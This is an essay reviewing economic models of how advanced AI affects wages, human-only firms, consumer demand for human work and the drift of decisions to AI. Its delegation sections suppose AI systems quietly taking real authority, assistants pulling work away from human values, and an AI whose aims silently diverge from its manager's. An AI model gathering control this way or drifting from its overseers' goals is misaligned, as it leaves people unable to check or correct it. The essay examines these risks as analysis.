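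### Why the specialists still have jobs

The human firms survive ASI because specialists will work for little and the niche is too small for AI to benefit from scale. A specialist in a team of six makes 13.8 units and would accept a wage of 0.25, so a human firm could sell at 0.0181 a unit without losing its workers. An AI firm in the niche has to stop at 3.66 copies, because that many make 187 units and buyers want at most 200. At that size its output costs 0.0195 a unit. In the deep market the AI firm can keep growing, and its cost per unit falls towards zero.

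The small difference between 0.0181 and 0.0195 gives each specialist a wage of 0.269, less than 8% above the outside option. If the specialists could get 0.27 elsewhere, for instance from savings or a more generous state benefit, all twelve would leave. They would be slightly better off, and the economy would have no human-only firms. A 7% fall in the price of running an AI copy would also close the firms, unless the outside option fell too. A modest improvement in AI would have the same effect, because under the paper's production formula, AI firms could undercut the humans in the niche once AI's task skill rose from 12 to a little over 13.

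Imas and colleagues say that the ASI regime describes outcomes around the threshold of superintelligence, and they do not consider what happens to human employment if AI improves further. They stress that their results are scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, not forecasts. The example therefore shows that human firms can coexist with superintelligence at its threshold, but gives little reason to expect them to last.

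The paper also proves a winner-take-all result in which every firm consists only of machines. Under some technical conditions, this happens if AI exceeds every possible mixture of human abilities and a copy of the AI costs no more than a person's outside option. People in the example avoid this outcome because they will work for a quarter of what a copy costs.

### How much of the economy the niche is

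The demand curve sets an upper limit on what each market is worth to its buyers. If they got everything they wanted for free, the value to them would be the area under the curve, a triangle with a height of 0.3 and a base of 200N:

½ × 0.3 × 200N = 30N

The niche is therefore worth at most 30. Next to a deep market of size 100, worth at most 3,000, it makes up about 1% of the total. Next to a deep market of size 1,000, it makes up 0.1%. The paper lets the deep market grow without limit, so the niche's share approaches zero while the specialists' jobs and wages stay the same. The model doesn't fix the ratio between the two markets, and the paper doesn't estimate it for any real economy.

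Under ASI, a single firm of about 215 AI copies could make the roughly 19,300 units that a deep market of size 100 would take. The two human-only firms make 165 units. They are two of the about three firms in the economy but produce less than 1% of its output, even though humans make almost nine out of ten units within the niche.

These figures for a market of size 100 were calculated from the paper's formulas. Imas and colleagues checked their four regimes numerically in the limit of an infinitely large deep market, but have not proved that finite economies approach the same outcomes.

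Unlike the diners in the restaurant example, the buyers in this niche would switch to AI for a saving of any size.

### Two ways for people to lose their jobs

With an outside option of 0.25, nearly everyone in the example accepts lower pay and keeps working. To study how people leave, Imas and colleagues raise the outside option to 1, the cost of an AI copy.

In one case, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. Human-only firms have already left the niche, and a single firm of eleven members serves it. Initially, 4.58 of those members are specialists (the model allows fractions of people and firms). The firm gradually replaces its specialists as AI improves, employing 2.39 when the AI's skill reaches 3.15 and none at about 3.30. The firm stays open throughout.

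In the other case, the AI's skill stays at 4 and its coordination rises from 0.80. The twelve specialists move from mixed firms into human-only firms as the AI improves. When its coordination reaches about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only ones, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero, even though the human firms are exactly as productive as before. The number of human-only firms rises until just before they all close, so it would be a misleading sign of their prospects. Wages would be a better one, since they fall from 1.14 to 1 before the firms close.

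Which of these happens depends on whether humans and AI work better together or apart. If their skills complement each other, mixed firms win and employment falls gradually. Separate firms win when mixing would weaken both sides, for instance when AI is better at both the tasks and coordination. Employment can then collapse once one kind of firm becomes cheaper than the other. The paper shows that an economy can shift from gradual to sudden job loss as AI improves, so unemployment might rise slowly and then jump.

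The sudden exit happens well before AI coordination reaches 1, and even before it reaches the human coordinators' 0.97. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an essay for general readers by the same authors, is mainly about such thresholds. By their account, today's AI is still some way from reaching them. Their paper cites estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord in which the output of AI teams grows with team size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the example's specialists. They add that the estimates probably understate the value of AI teams, because the figures leave out how much faster a team can finish a job.

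Coordination above 1 does not always leave humans a niche either. Another of the paper's examples has one large market and an outside option equal to the cost of a copy. Small human firms survive when AI coordination is 1.005 but not when it is 1.010, although this calculation considered only all-human and all-AI firms. Wages fall to the outside option when the human firms close. Imas and colleagues conclude that even a small employer can keep wages up, so its disappearance can matter more to workers than its share of output suggests. This is a fair point in favour of niches, because a human sector with 1% of output could still keep its workers' pay above the minimum they would accept.

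### Buyers, owners and decisions

Whether humans as a group end up richer or poorer in this model depends on who the buyers are. The paper represents the buyers as a single abstract player and does not say whether they are the fourteen workers, other people or AI-run firms.

That choice matters a great deal to the workers. With a deep market of size 100 and no AI, the workers receive about 54, and buyers gain only about 0.2 beyond what they pay. Under ASI, the workers receive 3.2 and the buyers gain roughly 2,800. If the fourteen people are also the buyers, they are about fifty times richer than before despite their lost wages. If the buyers are AI-run firms or a few wealthy families, the fourteen have only their small wages and whatever they can get elsewhere. A specialist's pay still buys about fourteen units of the product she makes, as it did before AI, because its price has fallen in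 proportion to her wage. It buys much less of anything whose price has not fallen, including AI copies.

Firms rent AI copies at a fixed price, but the paper also doesn't specify who owns the AI or the computers and collects the rent. Firms earn no profit. Even the giant firm in the deep market earns none, because an outsider could replace it by offering buyers a better deal. A real company in that position would probably face no such rival and could keep much of the 2,800 for its owners. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that real conditions differ, and they expect regulation, competition among AI providers, capacity limits and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single firm from taking over this way.

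The paper also leaves open who sets a firm's goals, since "human-only" and "AI-only" describe only who does the work, and every firm in the model produces as cheaply as it can. The equations are the same whether an AI system or a human board runs the giant firm. But in the economy with a deep market of size 100, humans direct less than 1% of output if an AI system runs that firm and nearly all of it if a human board does.

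Imas addresses these questions in *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), which evaluates the effects of eleven economic policies on agency and democratic empowerment separately from their effects on welfare and resilience. A model of wages and employment covers part of welfare and resilience, but almost none of agency and democratic empowerment.

In the model, an outcome is stable only if no outsider can propose a reorganization that every group of workers, and the consumers, would accept, even with lump-sum payments to win them over. Each group therefore has a veto, but it is a mathematical device for selecting the most efficient arrangement under a given level of technology, not a form of human influence. Workers cannot use it to block the improvements in AI that lower their wages from one regime to the next.

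The model allows a direct calculation of leverage. Before AI, a strike by all fourteen people would end production. Under minimal AGI, it would cost buyers nothing, because AI firms would run more copies and sell the missing units at the same price of 0.20. The same is true in the niche under ASI. One AI firm of 3.66 copies could supply all 187 units for 3.66, which is what the niche's producers receive now. The specialists would lose a total of 0.23, the amount by which their combined wages exceed their outside option. In practice, a shortage of computers might give strikers some power for a while, but in the model copies are always available. Humans therefore lose their leverage over buyers in the first AI regime, when everyone still has a job and total wages are about two thirds of their pre-AI level.

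## Whether demand for human work could keep the human sector large

In the model of Imas and colleagues, specialists keep their jobs by working for very little, and their buyers would switch to AI for even a tiny saving. The outlook is more hopeful if buyers want a person, as when patients insist on human nurses and concertgoers on human pianists. Those customers would not switch to cheaper AI, and the human sector could grow large because everything else becomes cheap.

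### Why spending might move towards people

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol studied why concerts kept getting more expensive. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now makes many times more in an hour. Factory wages rise with productivity, and orchestras must raise pay too or lose their players, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It raises musicians' share of spending as long as audiences keep coming.

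Suppose a family spends $900 a month on machine-made goods and $100 on piano lessons from a human teacher. Machine-made goods then become a hundred times cheaper. The family takes five times as many, has all it wants, and pays $45 for them. If it puts the other $955 into lessons, and other families do the same, they bid up the price of the few teachers' time. The human share of the family's budget rises from 10% to 95.5%. (This is the case of an elasticity below 1.)

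Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in a 2019 chapter on AI and economic growth. In their model, automated tasks become cheap and make up a smaller share of the economy, which favours labour, but more tasks also become automated, which favours capital. Labour can keep its share of income as automation proceeds if enough tasks stay with people.

Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that customers' tastes will keep the human sector large. What he calls the relational sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and clergy as well as artists. He compares the coming change to the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings elsewhere. Imas relies on a 2021 paper by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who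 estimate that more than 75% of such shifts between sectors happen because people want different things as their incomes rise, while changes in relative prices explain only about a quarter. In a 2022 US survey, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. If AI makes everyone richer, everyone may start to spend as the richest households do now.

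Imas also notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. This is weak evidence that customers prefer human workers, since many of these jobs exist because machines cannot yet do them.

The taste for human work could be quite mild and still win. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, writes a person's satisfaction as

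u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human work, and N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can ever give. If N is 10, human work can add at most 1 unit of satisfaction, so people can live well without human work. Suppose there is always 1 unit of human work per person. Human work then receives 9% of spending when there are 10 units of machine-made goods per person, 52% when there are 50, and 99% when there are 100. By then, one more machine-made good is worth so little that the prices of these goods have fallen faster than their quantity has grown.

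Trammell says that standard growth models underrate the possibility that demand for human work could keep the human sector large, because they treat machines and consumer goods as a single "output" with a single price. In those models, labour keeps its share only if building machines requires it. In his model, machines can build machines without labour, but labour could still keep its share because people want things that humans provide, such as concerts.

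### What buyers pay for a human

Most experiments on people's preference for human work concern art, and many of them involve no money. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers show people the same work but tell some of them that AI made it. The people told this rate paintings as less beautiful and less valuable, even when they say they cannot tell human and AI works apart. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they did not have to pay anything.

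In an experiment with real bids, Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical product once they learned that a random group of others could not have it. Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid real money for art prints. A human-made print gained 44% in value when it was the only copy instead of one of many, while an AI-made print gained 21%. (Imas made a stronger claim to the podcaster Patel, apparently about the same experiment, when he said the number of copies made no difference to the AI print's value.) He thinks scarcity adds less value to AI-made prints because people assume an AI could always make another.

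This premium shrinks as the number of copies grows, so it can raise the price of individual works more easily than it can support jobs for millions of artists. It may support more jobs in nursing and teaching, because an hour with one patient or pupil is already exclusive.

In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, buyers offered no premium for computer games designed by people, who made them with the help of an AI coding agent. Buyers in the first study offered an average of 37 cents for a game that a person had designed and 47 cents for one that AI had designed alone. Games by 180 creative professionals also fetched less than the AI's. Across the studies, buyers who did not know who had designed a game offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who knew offered 6.0 cents more. The gap between those two figures is well within chance. Some of the buyers who knew had just designed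 games themselves and understood how much work it took.

Playing a computer game for a minute involves no contact with its designer, and in this experiment AI wrote the code for the human games too. The result therefore provides little evidence about therapy or nursing. Imas admits that the data he would need do not exist. He wants researchers to measure, service by service, how much customers would pay to keep one task human, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis when machines do everything else. Even if that premium were large, the human sector could still be small. As Trammell points out, a theatre ticket often costs more than a cinema ticket, but people spend far more in total on films.

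### What else the money could buy

The family in the piano example had $955 left over and wanted nothing else. Trammell expects real families to find other uses for the money, and he concludes that labour's share of income will probably approach zero in the long run.

Minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products will stay scarce, as human work will. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of US GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. Abundance also does little to make weapons, legal services or advertising cheaper when buyers are trying to have more than a rival. And some buyers may never have enough of certain goods, such as extra years of life.

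Time limits demand as well. In another of Trammell's formulas, L is the fraction of a person's time that goes to human-provided experiences:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Once N(1 − e^(−K)) exceeds 1, the person is best off spending no time on human-provided services, even if they are free. People who prefer driverless taxis would not take a human-driven one even if the ride were free. Human teachers could lose students for the same reason, since time with them is time not spent with an artificial teacher that may be better.

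Trammell's most persuasive argument is that new products can draw spending away from human work, even when people have all they want of existing goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive only a tiny share of spending, because inventors came up with cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today as rivals developed new drinks, even though the company has a monopoly on the original.

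In the first formula, new products raise N. If N rises in step with K, increasing machine-made goods from 10 units to 100 lowers the human share from 9% to 1%, instead of raising it from 9% to 99%. The taste for human work is the same in both cases. The result depends on whether inventors, including AI systems, keep developing products that people want as much as the previous ones.

Recent history partly supports Trammell. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer Americans spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, and that capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both trends should have raised labour's share of income, but it fell because new technology created more uses for capital.

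Imas replies that he is claiming only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, and that labour's total share may still fall. He points to the handmade clothes and hand-prepared meals that billionaires buy. A commenter below his essay, evidently Trammell, answers that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet the share that societies spend on performers is still close to zero after they have become hundreds of times richer. Today's billionaires can buy only today's products, so their spending is a poor guide to what equally rich people will buy when more products exist.

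Performers are a narrow test because the relational sector is much broader and includes work such as nursing and teaching. But those jobs have remained human while no machine could do them, and advanced AI would remove that advantage. Chess better supports Imas's argument, since computers have beaten the best players for decades and people still spend more to watch humans play than to watch computers.

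Trammell also describes two outcomes in which labour's share stays above zero but makes little difference to most people. It could settle below 5%, or a few top entertainers could keep it higher while everyone else's wages fall towards zero as a share of GDP. A labour share of 20% would look healthy in the national accounts even if a few thousand stars earned nearly all of it.

### Wages capped by the price of computing

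Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a labour share of zero by a different route. Suppose an AI system needs a certain amount of computing to do an hour of someone's work. No employer will pay that person more than the computing costs, however rich the economy becomes. Wages therefore have a ceiling, while income from computing grows with the number of computers. Labour's share of income can be no larger than

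human compute / (total computing resources + human compute)

where human compute is the computing needed to reproduce everyone's work.

Restrepo estimates human compute at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second per person and the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21. With eight billion people, the formula gives a ceiling on labour's share of almost 100%, which is too high to be a meaningful limit yet. The ceiling would fall to 5% only after computing capacity had grown by a factor of 150,000 to 150 million, depending on the estimate of human compute. Restrepo cites long-run estimates of computing capacity of up to 10^54, which would reduce labour's share to almost zero.

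His ceiling holds only if enough computing can make up for the absence of a human. He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist as skilled as the world's best, available at any hour and never tired, and doubts that they would still insist on a human one. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give athletes as a counterexample in *Discussion*, their comment on his paper. Sport matters to people because humans struggle and win, which no amount of computing can supply.

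Removing the ceiling would not by itself preserve labour's share. The hours people can work are roughly fixed, so if the economy grows a thousandfold, human work keeps its share only if the price of an hour of work also rises about a thousandfold. Restrepo calls work supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it and without its price rising excessively. His examples include the arts, hospitality and judicial work. Athletes' work could also be supplementary, even if they were irreplaceable.

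Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo's equations combine production and consumer tastes in a way that rules out people changing what they buy as they get richer. Imas relies on that effect, which Lashkari helped to estimate. The objection matters only where computing cannot replace a person, because the outcome there depends on how tastes change, which Restrepo's model leaves out. Elsewhere, the ceiling holds however tastes change, because computing can replace the person and nobody needs to pay more for the human version.

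### Jobs that society reserves for people

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages collapse once machines can do even the most complex human tasks. Even if the supply of harder tasks is endless, wages fall to what a machine would earn if automation outpaces investment, because too many people compete for the tasks that remain. Wages rise indefinitely only if enough hard tasks remain to keep labour scarce.

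In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages rise forever if a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, much as Aghion and his co-authors assume. If machines can do every task within twenty years, or within five, output grows about ten times as fast but wages collapse, after about three years in the five-year case. Korinek and Suh also add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of output. The fixed supply then limits investment, and wages peak after about ten years even if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be.

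Society could also keep some jobs human by choice. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep growing even after machines can do all work. Korinek and Suh also simulate a government that holds back automation to maximize wage growth. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100% of what the economy could have produced. This figure overstates the loss if people value having a human judge, because the model counts a machine's verdict and a person's as the same output. The simulated policy also holds back automation across the whole economy rather than protecting only a few professions.

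Such rules may not last. Korinek and Suh warn that human judges might become hard to defend if AI judges were demonstrably fairer, and that a robot priest could imitate human imperfections well enough to pass as human. Trammell told Patel that he sees these restrictions as transitional, because more efficient AI-run political systems would probably outcompete the others. A country that gives up most of its potential output to support wages would have to compete with countries that do not.

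Reserving a job for people can protect their decision share without doing much for their resource share. A country spends little on judges and lawmakers, but they decide a great deal. Reserving nursing would do more for the resource share, because a country spends a lot on nursing but nurses decide little.

### Where the customers' money comes from

Human carers and performers need customers who can pay. Patel describes a human economy in which people serve one another but also buy machine-made goods. The money they spend on those goods goes to a machine economy with no demand for human baristas, so it does not come back as wages.

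Suppose people spend a fraction h of their income on human work. Their income consists of wages W and an amount D from elsewhere, such as dividends or state benefits. If only people buy human work, then

W = h(W + D), which gives W = hD / (1 − h)

If h is 0.8 and D is 100, wages are 400. Human work then receives four fifths of everything people spend, which seems to support Baumol's argument. But wages at this h are always four times D, so they fall to zero if D does. In each round of spending, a fifth of the money goes to things other than human work and doesn't return to people as wages. A strong taste for human work therefore can't sustain wages unless people have other income.

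They could stop the leak by giving up all machine-made goods, which would make h equal to 1. Restrepo uses a version of this idea to argue that AGI cannot push total wages below their pre-AGI level, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and live as they did before. He grants that the argument fails if the zone must compete with the AGI economy for other scarce resources. For example, people would struggle to return to farming if they could not afford land.

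Employers have little reason to protect their customers' incomes. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the savings, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales. If a task costs $100 a day with a human and $30 with AI, the firm saves $70 a day by automating it. If the worker recovers $30 of her daily pay from a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 a day in sales. In an industry of ten equal firms, the firm that laid her off bears only $3.50 of that loss.

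Suppose also that automating a task carries an extra cost, which rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm then automates 66.5% of its tasks. If the ten firms could bind themselves to a common limit, they would stop at 35%, and automation would raise profit by about $6 per task position instead of about $1. Every manager can see this, but automating 66.5% is best for each firm whatever the others do. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss.

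According to the paper, a universal basic income would support people's living standards without changing the incentive to automate. A tax equal to the loss each firm imposes on its rivals, $31.50 per automated task in this example, would change that incentive.

The basic model holds wages fixed and assumes that the firms' owners spend nothing on the industry's products. According to the paper, the problem remains when these assumptions are relaxed. Owners' tastes still matter for the human sector, because businesses that sell human care to the rich could gain while those that serve laid-off workers close. A collapse of the whole economy is less likely. Imas told Patel that it would happen only if owners reached a hard limit on what they want to buy and also stopped investing. If owners keep investing, the economy could boom while ordinary cafés lose their customers.

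### What consumer spending leaves undecided

Demand for human workers does not by itself preserve human-run organizations. Imas acknowledges that a tailor or teacher whose personal touch customers value may still be selling her labour to the owners of capital. An AI-run company could employ every human nurse in a country and set their hours, pay and methods, which would meet patients' demand for human contact without any human directing the company.

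Consumers have even less control over investment. In Trammell's model, people help to produce what consumers enjoy, but machines alone build more machines. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units, of which households consume 200 and firms reinvest 800. If households spend 60% of their budgets on human work, they spend 120 units on it, or 12% of output. Whoever allocates the other 800 chooses which mines, laboratories and weapons the economy will have in twenty years. Investors have needed workers to build such things, so their plans have supported wages and depended on human cooperation. Patel points out that robots could end this.

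He gives Mark Zuckerberg as an example of how the very rich use their money. Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers, but most of his wealth stays in Meta, which builds data centres. Wealth also shifts over time towards people who save more. In a hypothetical case, two owners start out equally rich and each earn 10% a year on their wealth. One reinvests 90% of the income and spends the rest on machine-made goods. The other reinvests 30% and spends the rest on human cooks, teachers and musicians. After fifty years, the first owner holds 94% of their combined wealth. The human workers earn more than four times as much as at the start, but their share of the owners' combined income has fallen from 35% to 4%.

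Imas doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake. He says industrialists have usually wanted admiration too, and have ended up building libraries. He also expects returns on capital to fall as it accumulates, which would encourage spending. But he told Patel that he had no answer if wealth became so concentrated that a few people who did want it for its own sake were enough to matter. In the past, heirs and foundations eventually spent most great fortunes. Owners who lived much longer, or who found a way to keep a trust investing after their deaths, could prevent their fortunes from being spent.

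Even a very high human share of spending might coexist with little human control, because the share values goods at their prices. In Trammell's first formula, machine-made goods fall from 91% of spending to 1% while their quantity rises tenfold. Whoever directs the machines would command far more physical capacity than before, even though the machines' output would make up very little of measured spending. But if a rich buyer wanted those machines for a war or a research programme, the bidding would raise their price and the human share would fall. A persistently high human share would therefore offer some reassurance, because it would suggest that no such buyer had appeared yet.

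## Organizations that survive by handing decisions to AI

A freight company that stops reading its contracts and lets an AI system negotiate them may well survive. It keeps its name, owners and board, so people who count human-run companies will probably still include it. Suppose an industry has 100 human-run companies, and people make 90% of the decisions in each. Forty refuse to delegate to AI and close. The other sixty take over their customers and delegate until people make only 20% of the decisions. The number of companies has fallen by 40%, but the human share of the industry's decisions has fallen by 78%, from 90% to 20%.

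In this example, competition removes the companies where people made the most decisions, so the survivors are a biased sample. If AI systems now set the goals, spending and staffing of the sixty survivors, those companies may no longer be human-run under a strict definition, and they don't have to announce when this happens.

Teams of humans and AI assistants could produce the same effect on a smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with such teams before they compete with AI systems working alone. If the teams win because they are more efficient, but the assistants pull the teams' output away from human values, important work will drift from those values even though a person puts their name to every piece.

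### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board. Those executives often approve their divisions' projects without much scrutiny.

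In their model, a manager and a subordinate choose among projects that all look alike until somebody investigates. Some projects would do serious harm, so nobody picks one blindly. The manager learns the truth with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. A manager who knows the projects picks her favourite, worth B to her. A manager who doesn't will approve whatever a knowledgeable subordinate proposes, because his favourite is still worth αB to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If neither of them knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

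EB + (1−E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is what it costs her to investigate. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1−E)e.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, but an AI system fits the subordinate's role in their model. Suppose a manager learns the projects' payoffs 60% of the time, her human subordinate learns them 50% of the time, and the chance that his preferred project is also best for her (α) is 0.5. She controls 60% of decisions and he controls 20%. An AI system then replaces him. It learns the payoffs 95% of the time, α rises to 0.9, and she cuts back her own investigations until she learns the payoffs only 10% of the time. The AI now controls 85.5% of decisions, although she still has the right to overrule it on all of them.

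She has good reason to investigate less with the AI, because each increase in E is worth B(1−eα) to her, which is 0.75B with the human subordinate and only 0.145B with the AI. The more capable the AI is, and the better its aims fit hers, the less she gains from understanding what she signs. Her payoff also rises from 0.70B to 0.87B, not counting the effort of investigating. Humans can therefore make a smaller share of the decisions and be more satisfied with the results.

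However, her position is fragile. Aghion and Tirole hold α fixed, but if the AI's α fell from 0.9 to 0.5 without the manager noticing, her payoff would drop to 0.53B, less than she got with the human subordinate. A manager who rarely investigates is unlikely to notice the change soon.

AI more or less automatically creates several of the conditions that, in Aghion and Tirole's analysis, shift real authority to subordinates. One is overload, since a manager with too many projects cannot learn about each. Another is urgency. Their example is outside examiners who wait for a finished thesis before getting involved and then usually have to accept it. An AI system that sends a manager hundreds of proposals an hour creates both conditions. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the final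 signature. For example, a manager who picks one of three plans has no say over which plans were left out.

None of this would lower the human share of decisions in a firm staffed by people, because any real authority one person loses goes to another person. When the subordinates are AI systems, that authority passes to them and the human share falls.

Firms do have one motive not to hand decisions to AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes a model in which a company lets its employees make decisions that AI would make better, because employees who no longer decide anything stop developing their judgment. This motive lasts as long as the company needs their judgment for something.

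In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that monarchs went through a version of this, beginning with absolute power and ending as figureheads with very little room to manoeuvre. He expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT, and he thinks voters may feel better represented in the short run. The manager's rising payoff follows the same pattern.

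### Losing market share and losing decisions

The share of decisions made by people across an economy can fall in two ways. Organizations where people make many of the decisions may lose business to organizations where people make few, or people may make fewer of the decisions inside organizations that keep their business.

| | Output share before | Output share after | Human decision share before | Human decision share after |
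|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Group B | 50% | 70% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Whole economy | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The total after the change is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.32, so the economy has lost 0.18. To find the between-organization part, move the output and leave the decision shares at their old values:

(0.3 − 0.5) × 0.8 + (0.7 − 0.5) × 0.2 = −0.12

The within-organization part is the drop inside Group A, weighted by its new share of output:

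0.3 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.06

The Price equation, which Harré applied to firms, makes this same split.

The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If Group A delegates first, while it still makes half of the output, the within-organization part is 0.10 and the between-organization part is 0.08. Anyone who publishes such figures should also give the order.

A niche directly affects only the between-organization part of the decline. Suppose it permanently holds Group A at half of output. The human decision share still falls from 0.50 to 0.40, because people inside Group A decide less than they did. The niche prevents 0.08 of the 0.18 decline. It cannot prevent the full between-organization part of 0.12, because the output it keeps in Group A now comes from organizations that have themselves delegated decisions. If Group A kept delegating until its human decision share reached 0.2, the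 total would be 0.20 regardless of Group A's market share.

Whether a niche also slows delegation depends on what its customers are paying for. Diners who want human waiters may not care who sets the menu, the prices and the staff rota. An owner who gives those decisions to an AI system cuts her costs and keeps her diners. The human-run restaurant next door competes for those diners, so it has to do the same. The niche protects both restaurants from AI-run chains, but not from each other. Staff can also lose their jobs even if the organization survives. In *Organizing Intelligence*, the mixed firm stays open but replaces its specialists.

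A firm that delegates decisions to AI will lose customers if they are paying for a human decision and can tell whether they got one. Litigants who insist on a human judge want a person to weigh the case. A judge who signs AI-drafted rulings unread gives them much less than that, but they will object only if they find out. A niche can also help keep decisions with humans by leaving its firms enough profit to afford slower decisions. Under free entry, new firms compete that profit away, so it lasts only if something like a licence limits how many firms can open.

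### Delegation that no single firm can refuse

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models why people might check AI output less than is collectively good for them. The model has five strategies, ordered here from most to least scrutiny. A user can rebuild the reasoning behind an answer before accepting it, work towards an answer with the AI in several rounds, audit each finished answer, audit only when the stakes are high, or accept answers unless an error is obvious.

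Users switch strategies depending on how much they trust the system, which errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. People who care mostly about volume gradually come to accept answers by default and tend to keep doing so. Fluent, confident answers keep their trust high and hide mistakes that might have changed their minds. People who start out suspicious are more likely to end up auditing selectively.

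Hila describes the collective problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each user does best by delegating, whatever the others do, yet everyone would be better off if everyone checked. To explain why users get stuck, Hila adapts an equation from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technological lock-in. The benefit of adopting path A when n users have adopted it is

U = P(n)/C + rn

P is the quality of the results, C is the effort needed to get them, and r is the gain to a user from each additional user who makes the same choice. In Arthur's version, a path becomes steadily more attractive as more people adopt it. In Hila's, quality falls once adoption passes some threshold, because errors spread and people lose the ability to catch them.

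The following example of the trap uses invented numbers. A hundred firms write market reports. A firm that checks its reports spends two hours of staff time on each and gets 98% right. A firm that delegates spends one hour. If only one firm delegates, 90% of its reports are right, but if all hundred do, each firm's errors contaminate the others' sources and only 40% are right. Let r be 0.002.

| | Everyone else checks | Everyone else delegates |
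|---|---|---|
| This firm checks | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| This firm delegates | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Firms do better by delegating in both columns, so all hundred delegate and get 0.60 each, when they could have had 0.69. None of them closes. A firm that went back to checking while the others delegated would drop to 0.49.

Hila calls the resulting state "delegation lock-in" and describes two alternatives. In one, a lasting minority of users keeps checking because they value understanding or because people around them expect it. In the other, institutions change the payoffs by requiring audits, disclosure and records of where material came from. A niche of customers who pay extra for checking could support the minority. In the invented example, a premium worth 0.11 would make checking profitable for a firm even if every other firm had delegated.

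Hila presents the scheme as a sketch of plausible paths. The dilemma depends on an assumed ordering of payoffs, which would not hold in a trade where clients quickly catch bad reports and punish the firm that wrote them.

### A forecast of lost judgment

Delegation matters more if people cannot take the decisions back later. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments reach this point through policy myopia, the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow structural risks. In this account, AI-driven media amplify whatever is most dramatic, human deliberation starts to look too slow, and officials delegate more and gradually lose the ability to challenge AI recommendations, even as elections and budgets continue.

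The model tracks that ability as a quantity C, which changes each year according to

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09)

where D is the share of decisions that officials delegate. The 0.08 is erosion from delegation, and the 0.09 is atrophy, which applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. With full delegation and no use, C shrinks by 17% a year. About 16% of it remains after ten years and 6% after fifteen. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years in the baseline, 40 to 50 years with slower decay and 8 to 12 years with faster decay. Formal channels for contesting decisions delay it without preventing it.

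Sahoo takes the fact that all three scenarios reach a point of no return as a sign of robustness. But the equation has no term that could make C grow. Officials cannot learn, retrain or hire, so capacity can only hold steady or fall, and any steady rate of decay will eventually carry it below any threshold. The choice of rates affects the date alone. (Sahoo also reports that a full set of institutional reforms leads to recovery, which this equation cannot produce.)

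The rates have weak support. For atrophy, Sahoo cites a 2009 article by Lewandowsky and colleagues, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, as evidence that complex skills decline by 10–20% a month without practice. For erosion, Sahoo cites a 2021 paper by Leggett as a study of organizational succession, but its title concerns superintelligence and corporate capitalism. Going by their titles, neither looks like a source for how fast an institution loses its judgment.

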